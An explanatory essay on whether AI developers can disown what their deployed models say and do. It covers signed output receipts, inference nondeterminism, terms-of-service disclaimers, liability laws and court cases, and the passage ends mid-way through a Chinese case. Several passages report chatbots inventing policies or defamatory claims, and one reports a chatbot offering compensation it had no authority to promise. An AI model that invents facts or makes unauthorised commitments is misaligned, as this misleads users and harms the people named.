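# Should AI developers be unable to disown what their deployed models say and do?

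## What it means to disown a model's output

The outputs of a deployed AI model include text, pictures and, increasingly, actions taken through other software, such as sending an email or buying a ticket. When an output does damage, the company behind the model can disown it by denying that the model produced it, or by admitting that the model did but denying responsibility for it. Several programmers and researchers have proposed keeping a record of outputs that the company cannot later deny. How much such a record would help depends on which denial the company makes, as two cases show.

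In January 2026 a viral post on the social network X used a screenshot to claim that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had banned a user and reported them to the authorities. BleepingComputer reported the company's denial in *Anthropic: Viral Claude "Banned and reported to authorities" message isn't real*. Nothing suggests that the denial was false, but outsiders had no way to check it. Screenshots are poor evidence, as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab showed by rewriting a ChatGPT exchange in a web browser and publishing the convincing result. In April 2026 an executive at the Argentine financial firm Belo posted a screenshot of a suspension notice from Anthropic, which had cut off more than 60 of the firm's accounts. This notice was genuine, but a reader with only the two images could hardly have told which to believe. Belo got its access back after the suspension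 turned out to be a mistake, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO, and issues warning*.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved the other kind of dispute. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within a week, but was refused because the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. An Air Canada representative who received Moffatt's screenshot of the chat admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The airline's formal response included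 a boilerplate denial of "each and every" allegation, but the airline never offered another version of the conversation.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The ruling is a modest precedent. Business Law Today points out that it comes from a tribunal, not a court, and the law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, adds that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

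### Authenticity, legal attribution and endorsement

The two cases raise different questions. Authenticity is whether a particular system produced the output. Legal attribution is whether the law treats the output as the statement or act of a particular person or company. Endorsement is the company's assurance that the output is true, or that the company will honour it.

Only authenticity was in doubt with the ban screenshot, but the authenticity of Moffatt's was practically settled by February 2023, when the representative replied, and the parties then argued about attribution. Rivers held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise, because the airline owed its customer reasonable care, its chatbot gave a misleading answer, and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been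 in without that answer. Air Canada never endorsed the answer, and Rivers did not find that it had. A company can therefore be legally liable for words it never endorsed and would have corrected at once.

Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had digitally signed every answer. Moffatt could have proved beyond dispute that the chatbot wrote the sentence about the 90 days, but would have gained almost nothing, since the airline had already conceded the words. The airline would still have made the same argument about agents and servants. A signature on paper often means assent, but a signature that a server adds automatically to every output doesn't show that anyone agrees with it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), which presents a design for signing the responses of hosted models, states that a signed response does not show that the output is true, that no hidden instructions shaped it, or that a particular version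 of the model produced it.

### Why nobody can run the conversation again

For several reasons, people cannot rely on putting the same question to the same system and getting the same answer. If anyone could do this, signatures would be largely unnecessary.

The user sees only part of the model's input. A developer trains a model and usually also runs it on its own servers. A deployer, such as an airline, pays for access and places the model behind a chat window. The deployer normally writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each question and that the user usually does not see. It might contain the refund policy or an instruction to discuss only flights. Other software between the user and the model can change both the input and the answer. Guan lists layers that fill in default settings, rewrite prompts, insert policy text and redact answers. A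 customer who types the same question into a different chat window is therefore testing the model under different conditions.

Chance also affects a model's answers. A language model builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that at the decisive point in an answer about refunds, the model assigns 97 per cent to a token that leads to the right policy and 3 per cent to one that leads to the wrong policy. A customer who received the wrong answer and then asked another twenty times would have a 54 per cent chance (0.97 to the power of 20) of never seeing it again. Failure to reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence that somebody faked it.

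Operators can turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that hosted models' answers vary even then. In its test, which *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) summarises, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers, which first differed at around the 103rd token. The answers vary because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, as LMSYS explains in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 comes to 1. Much smaller discrepancies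 can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software takes, and the texts then diverge. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. Developers could therefore offer repeatable answers if they accepted the drawbacks.

Repeatability doesn't help, though, once the system has changed, and a bad answer is a reason to change it. The Air Canada representative who admitted the chatbot's words were misleading also wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Sometimes a developer switches a model off entirely. In June 2026, after an order from the US government, Anthropic announced that it would "abruptly disable" Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "abruptly disabled" after US gov. ban* (2026). While a model is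 off, nobody outside the company can test what it would have answered.

In May 2024, screenshots of absurd and dangerous AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, spread online. In *AI Overviews*, its post about the affair, Google wrote that overviews recommending dangerous things about dogs in cars or smoking in pregnancy "never appeared", and encouraged readers to run the search themselves. It also conceded that other odd overviews were real and described more than a dozen technical improvements it had made since. Anyone who ran the searches after those fixes might well have found neither the fakes nor the genuine mistakes, leaving only what somebody had recorded at the time as evidence. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) likewise defines a binding record by the inputs and outputs logged at the moment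 of the action, without guaranteeing that anyone can reproduce them.

### Hashes, signatures and non-repudiation

An ordinary log will not do as such a record, because whoever keeps it can edit it. Two cryptographic tools deal with this.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called its hash. The functions in the US federal standard, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produce hashes of 160 to 512 bits. They are designed so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash, or find a text that matches a given hash, and any change to a text almost certainly changes its hash. If someone edits "90 days" to "30 days" in a stored answer, the answer no longer matches its old hash.

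A hash alone does not show who made the record, since anyone can compute one. A digital signature supplies this. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which everyone may know. A developer could use them like this:

1. It generates the two keys, guards the private key and publishes the public one.
2. When the model answers a request, the developer's server writes a short statement containing the request, the output and the time, and hashes it.
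3. The server computes a signature from the hash and the private key, and sends it to the user with the answer. Statement and signature together make a signed receipt.
4. The user keeps the receipt and can show it to a journalist or a judge.
5. That person hashes the statement again and checks the signature against the public key. If one character has changed, or if a different key made the signature, the check fails.

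This creates non-repudiation, which means the signer cannot credibly deny having made the record. *Non-repudiation*, a guide from the engineers' professional body IEEE, stresses that the evidence must convince a third party who was absent and trusts neither side. Simpler codes fail that test. If a company and its customer shared one secret key, the customer could check that a message came from the company but could also have forged it, so the check would not prove to a judge who wrote the message.

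Mathematically, a signature only links an output to a key, and somebody still has to establish whose key it is. In NIST's example, an impostor generates a valid key pair, signs something and passes the signature off as the US President's. Certificates from a trusted authority mostly solve this problem, but a thief who steals a private key can still sign as its owner, so IEEE describes non-repudiation as evidence, not absolute proof. A developer also can't use a signature to prove that an output never happened. In *We need OpenAI to digitally sign their API responses*, Panza hopes that signing would let users prove real answers and let OpenAI refute fakes. Refuting fakes works only if the developer signs everything and the public knows it, so that a missing signature looks suspicious, but this would also cast suspicion on honest users who have lost theirs.

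NIST's glossary definitions of *non-repudiation* invite confusion between authenticity and legal attribution. Most concern who sent or signed something, but one reads "The inability to deny responsibility for performing a specific act." A signature can't prevent a company from denying responsibility. Air Canada denied it even after admitting what its chatbot had said.

### The argument for binding records

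The published calls for signed outputs differ in their details, but the case behind them comes to roughly this:

1. The outputs of deployed models cause harm, to people who rely on them or to people they concern.
2. The proof of what a model produced lies mostly with the developer or the deployer, which often has a reason to deny it.
3. A record that its maker cannot deny would cure this.
4. The costs of such records, in privacy, money and openness to manipulation, are bearable.
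5. Developers should therefore be unable to deny what their deployed models produced.

As stated, the conclusion is only about authenticity. The claim that developers should also pay for harm caused by outputs, or stand behind those outputs, needs a further premise about the law or about what companies owe the public.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, although the scale of the harm is hard to measure. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) discusses an analysis by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times that found AI Overviews accurate about 90 per cent of the time. Over more than five trillion searches a year, that would mean tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. This is an upper estimate, because many searches trigger no overview. Most wrong answers presumably hurt nobody, but even a very small fraction of that number would be a lot of people.

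Moffatt's case fits the second premise badly. The customer's proof was a screenshot, which anyone could have faked, but it was enough because the tribunal needed only to find the claim more likely than not and could accept evidence that a court might exclude. Air Canada had better evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been but produced none, so Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped it and used Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. The premise looks stronger where a user kept no record or the company contests the screenshot. *Sign your outputs*, a blog post from March 2026, describes the problem such a user faces: no major developer signs outputs, and outsiders cannot verify a screenshot or a log. The third premise then depends on how often people fail to get a remedy because they lack proof, which did not happen in *Moffatt*.

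Opponents of binding records have different reasons. Some hold that liability law is enough, together with discovery, the procedure by which a court makes each side hand over relevant documents. Others hold that a model's outputs are not statements by the company, so even a perfect record of them would prove nothing against it. Still others argue that users need conversations that nobody can prove took place. After private chats appeared in Google's search results, Nolan (2026) observed in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* that people bring chatbots legal and other personal problems they would not want made public.

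## How developers disclaim outputs, and which laws limit them

Whether liability law is enough on its own depends partly on how much liability a company can disclaim in advance. Developers do most of their disclaiming in their terms of service, the contract that a user accepts by opening an account or using the product. The current consumer terms at four large developers are OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's general US terms (2026) and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. The clauses concern legal attribution and endorsement, and none of the four companies denies in its terms that its models produce the outputs users receive.

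### What users accept

OpenAI warns that output "may not always be accurate" and may be offensive in ways that do not represent the company's views. Anthropic adds that errors can look convincing because they are detailed and specific. With these warnings, the companies decline to endorse what their models produce. All four developers also use their contracts to limit what they promise about quality. The law often reads into a sale an implied warranty, which is an unspoken promise that the product is of reasonable quality and fit for its purpose. The developers decline to make that promise by offering their products "as is", so a subscriber who complains only that an answer was wrong will struggle to show a breach of contract.

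Users also take on a duty to check. Under OpenAI's terms, they "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it, and Anthropic tells them not to rely on outputs or actions without independent confirmation. Moffatt won because a customer could reasonably rely on the chatbot, but a company with such terms could argue that reliance is less reasonable for a user who has agreed to check everything. Air Canada made a similar argument, pointing out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

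OpenAI and Anthropic both assign to the user whatever rights they have in an output, and Google promises not to claim ownership. These terms mostly concern copyright and don't settle who is responsible for what an output says, just as a newspaper that returns a column's copyright to the columnist has still published the column. The clauses on responsibility matter more. OpenAI makes users responsible for "Content", which includes outputs, and Anthropic makes them responsible for their inputs and for all actions Claude takes on their behalf. SpaceXSI's disclaimer is the bluntest: "We are not responsible for User Content or Agentic Actions." Its definition of agentic actions includes dealings with banks, so if Grok pays the wrong person, the contract leaves the loss with the user.

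Even if a user has a valid claim, a liability cap limits what the company will pay, and an indemnity may require the user to cover the company's losses.

| Company | Most it will pay | Who must indemnify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Businesses |
| Anthropic | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater | Every user |
| Google | $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Businesses, for unlawful use or breach of the terms |
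| SpaceXSI | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater | Every user |

Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. Moffatt's damages, roughly US$480, would have exceeded both. Google and SpaceXSI don't apply their liability caps to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. All four companies acknowledge that local law may override parts of their terms.

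The companies differ over where a user can bring a claim. OpenAI requires arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a sitting judge, and bars class actions. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still use small-claims courts. Google sends disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. SpaceXSI names two counties in Texas, requires confidential arbitration if that clause fails, and gives users one year to bring a federal claim. Arbitration keeps most disputes out of public view, so outsiders learn little about how often outputs cause losses or how the company explains them.

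### People who never agreed

A contract binds the people who make it. Google notes that its terms give outsiders no legal rights, and by the same principle the terms cannot take any away. Suppose Claude, at a user's request, writes a false accusation against the user's neighbour, and the neighbour sues Anthropic. The neighbour never accepted the $100 cap, the duty to check or the "as is" clause. Anthropic could use the indemnity to seek reimbursement from the user, but that would be a separate dispute, and few private users could pay a large judgment. Warnings might still affect the neighbour's case indirectly, because a court may consider how readers would have understood the accusation.

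When an airline uses a developer's model, the airline's customer may have accepted the airline's website terms, but the developer's contract is with the airline. Such contracts can also put risk on the developer. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI indemnifies customers who build on its models against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions such as infringement the customer should have known about. A developer can evidently choose to accept responsibility for some consequences of its models' outputs.

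California's Family Code also lets minors disaffirm, or cancel, most contracts, and a minor's heirs can do so if the minor dies. OpenAI allows minors aged 13 and over to use its services with a parent's permission, so some users may be able to cancel their agreement to its terms entirely.

### How often models warn, and whether readers heed them

Few people read terms of service, so developers also put warnings in the product. Some are fixed lines beside the chat, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The model writes others into its answers, such as a statement that it is not a doctor.

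Models' own warnings have become rarer, at least in medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, and ignored suggestions to see a doctor. Such statements appeared in 26.3 per cent of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4 per cent from the 2023 models, 7.5 per cent from the 2024 models and 0.97 per cent from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. The 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, but the later decline covers models from several companies.

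The same researchers gave models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. Their figures for individual models don't support the second number. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8 per cent of the X-rays and about 27 per cent of both the mammograms and the skin photographs, so a simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10 per cent. That is still a decline from 2023, but a much smaller one than reported. The researchers also used the developer interface, so their results would not include any warning that a consumer app displays around the answer.

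Sharma and colleagues found that models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have decided that better models need fewer warnings, but the researchers could not tell why the warnings disappeared. However, *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) reports that chatbots still often gave medical disclaimers when researchers asked them for remedies, although the disclaimers varied by chatbot and date.

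A missing warning matters less if readers ignore warnings. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes. In an experiment with 603 Americans, some read a one-sided article on trickle-down economics, labelled as ChatGPT's work, and then saw the warning. It did not significantly change their trust in AI or how far they adopted the article's claims, though with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims reduced its influence.

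Longer warnings seem to change what people think of the chatbot more than what they do with its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, some saw a label saying only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a permanent banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. One version of the banner added a sentence about harm to relationships. Both versions lowered trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly reduced people's belief that they were in the right or increased their willingness to repair the conflict, though by the threshold the researchers set in advance, the data don't rule out a small reduction in that belief.

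Evidence from medical advice is weaker but similar. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people about 15 imaginary chatbot exchanges, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. Telling people to be suspicious may not work either. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which participants were told to check every piece of AI advice, and the instruction helped in only one. A developer that gave a warning has therefore not shown that the warning prevented much reliance.

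### Explanations after an incident

Once an output has caused trouble, the company has to explain it, and outsiders can check some explanations better than others.

Developers most often disclaim an output by calling it a hallucination, the usual term for a model's confident invention. A developer who uses the term admits that the output was false but does not explain why the model produced it. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, complained that it logged them out when they changed computers. A support chatbot called Sam replied that company policy allowed only one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that this was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Customers could test whether the restriction existed by using a second computer, but they could not find out whether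 the model had made up the policy by chance, drawn it from an outdated document or followed a badly written system prompt.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer to *Raine v. OpenAI* that November, the company attributed the death at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. It cited its rules against minors using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and against users seeking help to harm themselves or bypassing safety measures. It also cited the clause under which users rely on outputs at their own risk, and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

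The rules that OpenAI cited are public, but it filed the transcripts of the conversations under seal, so the judge and the parties can read them but the public can't. The two sides disagreed mainly about context and cause, and even a complete record of the messages would not settle either. It would show whether Adam broke a rule, but a user's breach doesn't prove that the developer took reasonable care, particularly if the developer could have foreseen that teenagers would break the rule.

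xAI, as it then was, blamed a person. On 14 May 2025 Grok's account on X began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, in violation of its policies. It did not name the person. Grok had posted the replies publicly, so their authenticity was hardly in doubt, but only xAI held the history of the prompt and knew who had permission to change it. Even if the explanation was true, it answered the question of endorsement better than that of legal attribution, since employers are often liable for what employees do at work against instructions.

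xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to review changes before they went live and to monitor the bot around the clock. Publication lets outsiders read the instructions that the company claims to use, but they cannot confirm that its servers use the same text. It also leaves out whatever else shapes an answer. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, separate from the language model, which had been active for 16 hours.

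### Laws that remove a defence

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section came from AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

Hardly anyone had tried the defence. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for senators, acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with it and cited Air Canada as having tried it. The briefing reproduced a press account in which the airline called its chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the words were Rivers's summary of what he took the airline's argument to imply.

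The law leaves developers other defences. The state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. As amended, the section expressly allows evidence about causation, about whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and about the fault of others. A developer can't argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that no careful developer would have expected the model to act that way. In a negligence case, those arguments may rest on the same facts. The section also wouldn't bar OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, because that claim is about the user's fault and not the machine's. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, since the section removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing.

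Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024. A company accused of breaking a statute that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". For example, a shop whose chatbot gave customers false information about refunds could not use the chatbot's role as a defense. The rule doesn't cover defamation or ordinary negligence claims outside those statutes.

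American contract law addressed this problem before chatbots existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another agent, and two agents can do so even if no human knew what they had agreed to. The drafters treated the program as a tool and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, since "the tool has no independent volition of its own". They foresaw that later programs might act autonomously and left courts to work out the consequences.

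The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise protects contracts that electronic agents make, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act therefore doesn't settle whether the action is attributable to the company, which is the point the company would dispute. Neither statute makes every chatbot answer a binding promise. A customer still has to show an offer and an acceptance, and the company may argue that the customer must have noticed an obvious mistake.

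The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution. An optional provision protects that person if they could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that they did not expect it. A customer offered a slightly reduced fare by an airline's chatbot could hold the airline to the deal, but a customer who talked the chatbot into selling a first-class ticket for a dollar probably could not. The Model Law has legal force only where a legislature enacts it, and it covers contracts, so it would not help someone with no contract who is harmed by an output.

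Two New York bills would limit the use of disclaimers. Assembly Bill A222, from the 2025–26 session, would make businesses liable for certain losses when their chatbots give customers materially misleading information, and would stop them from disclaiming that liability. Senate Bill S7263 covers chatbots that give advice for which a person would need a professional licence, as in medicine or law. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability. Both bills apply to the "proprietor", the business that operates the chatbot, and exclude developers that merely license their technology to that business. A developer would therefore be covered if it ran its own chatbot, but not if it only licensed a model to an airline that ran one.

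The European Union's new Product Liability Directive limits disclaimers more firmly. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. No contract can exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to that person, so a $100 cap would not apply. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under their control.

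The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as Moffatt's, or harm to reputation alone. It is less clear how far it covers bad advice. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. A columnist had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the inaccurate column did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, national courts would have to decide whether the software was defective or had merely supplied wrong information.

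## When courts treat an output as the company's own statement

The EU's new directive does not help someone whose reputation suffers because of a chatbot's false answer. That person has to rely on older law, which requires them to show who made the statement. Courts in Germany, China and the United States have considered whether a company is responsible for what its model says. They have reached different results, partly because some claimants wanted an order to stop and others wanted compensation.

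### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

The most detailed ruling, LG München I (2026), came from a regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) in Munich on 28 May 2026. It concerned two connected publishing companies. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Accepting the suggestion produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced a similar overview. Between them, the overviews linked the publishers to unrelated firms, described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never took place, and advised readers what to do. Both cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

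Google pleaded that it didn't know whether the overviews had appeared, and the court left open whether an operator may plead ignorance of its own system's output. The publishers had emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a later results page. That was enough for an interim injunction, which only requires a claimant to make the facts credible.

The main dispute was about direct and indirect liability. Under German law, someone whose own conduct harms another's reputation is directly liable and must stop, even if they were not at fault. Someone who only contributes to the harm, for instance by making another person's article easy to find, is indirectly liable and has lighter duties. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied the lighter duties to search engines. They don't have to check the pages they list, and must act only when someone notifies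 them of a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. A search engine loses this protection if it adopts the content as its own, meaning a reasonable user would think it had taken responsibility for what the content says.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information and had not adopted any of it as its own. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they answered the query, arranged the material under headings that no source used, and ended with advice. It gave most weight to the invented claims that the publishers were connected with the other firms and frequently changed names, which appeared on none of the linked pages. The court reasoned that Google had to accept the results as its own because it had introduced the system and only it could influence the algorithms. The court legally attributed the overviews to Google without finding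 that Google had endorsed them or suggesting that anyone there had read them.

Google also claimed the protection that search engines had received in 2018. The Federal Court had reasoned that people could not make sense of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check would endanger those services. It added that a search engine cannot easily investigate the pages it lists because it has no contact with the people who wrote them. The Munich judges thought overviews were different because links already make the web usable, which makes an overview a convenience, and because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anybody. A 2013 ruling had required search engines to act on autocomplete suggestions only after notice, but it did not help Google because autocomplete suggests a question while an overview supplies an answer. Google also could not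 use the EU's exemption for companies that host other people's content, because this content was its own.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If an overview contains an invented claim, the victim cannot sue the owners of the linked websites, because they never made it. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the victim would have no one to sue over a claim that took some investigation to disprove.

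At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that they could, but compared them to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. Under German press law, a headline can be unlawful by itself, even if the article would correct the impression. An overview also makes sense by itself, and these contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. A prominent warning would have addressed the missing hint of unreliability, but probably would not have exempted Google from the court's general rule that a speaker can be liable for a statement that further research would refute.

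The court did not decide whether Google is liable before anyone complains. It thought a duty to check might begin only with notice, but this didn't affect the case because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. Google replied to the email that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

The court gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression. It classed the remark about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly even when the opinion is unreasonable. But this opinion rested on a false connection with other companies, and it came from an algorithm rather than from anyone's conviction. The judges also reasoned that offering AI search is mainly a commercial activity. Google therefore had to answer for the statement as its own without receiving the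 full protection that a person would get for a sincere opinion. Holding Google responsible while giving it less protection is consistent if attribution depends on who controls the system and free speech protection depends on whether a person is expressing a view.

German law makes the speaker prove a factual claim that damages somebody's reputation, and Google could not do so with unhappy customers' reviews. But the publishers lost on two points. The court did not think that linking them with a debt-collection business was damaging enough for this rule to apply, so they had to prove that claim was false, and they had not. They also asked for a ban on the statement that they sold subscriptions dishonestly, but neither overview contained it, and at most readers might have inferred it.

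The court ordered Google to stop making the other claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages. Google had pointed out that the overviews had since changed, but the judges replied that the same claims could reappear. On 12 June Google announced that it would appeal and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No decision on the appeal had become public by early December. The higher regional court in Munich will make the final decision in these proceedings, because German law does not allow appeals over interim injunctions to the Federal Court of Justice.

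### How far other German courts agree

A regional court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling on 24 September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case, which was about a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. A colleague had searched for his name together with the German word for suspension from duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than AI Overviews, attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter.

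The Aachen judges relied on the Munich court's reasoning and on the two complaints. They thought Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. That test is doubtful, because a model that confuses two professors might also accept an objection from a professor who really had been convicted. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, would be a better check.

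In September 2025, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading a claim that Grok had made in a public reply on X. The chatbot had said that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, received much of its funding from taxpayers, which Campact denied. The court reasoned that xAI had adopted the claim by publishing it through Grok's account. Attribution is easier here than in a private chat, because readers saw a finished post on an account that the company ran.

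The regional court in Frankfurt considered a different kind of harm that month. Plastic surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement, and the court dismissed their application because the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports. The judges still thought that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, because Google dominates search and websites lose visitors when users read only the summary. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* concludes that companies could use antitrust law against false AI texts. Such a claim depends on what a dominant company does to its competitors or customers, so a court might not need to decide whether the text is the company's statement.

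Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company sued for trade mark infringement over AI Overviews and AI Mode. When users asked for "scent twins" of its perfumes, meaning cheaper imitations, both features named suppliers and linked to their websites. Under EU law, a business infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The judges held that Google met neither condition. They thought a reasonably attentive user would see the texts as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write content of its own, so Google did not need to distance itself from the texts. The unfair-competition claim also failed, because a search engine does not compete with a perfume seller.

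The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the two rulings do not necessarily contradict each other. The texts in the Berlin case stayed close to the linked pages, while those in the Munich case added invented connections and advice. The Berlin case also tested whether Google was promoting perfumes, a narrower question than whether it had made a false statement about someone. These differences explain the outcomes, but the courts still disagreed about control. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms. The Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence on what the texts contained, because that depended on which third-party information matched the query. If the Berlin court's view applied to defamation, Google would have a much better defence. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the German rulings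 as converging on liability, but it does not discuss the Berlin ruling.

### Promises and product descriptions

A false accusation can damage its victim even if nobody meant it, but a promise normally binds a company only if the company agreed to it or led the customer to believe it had. The Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes, applied this distinction in a ruling that became public in January 2026.

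A user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university's campuses and received false information. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the error, offered 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) in compensation if the information was wrong, and suggested suing in Hangzhou. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

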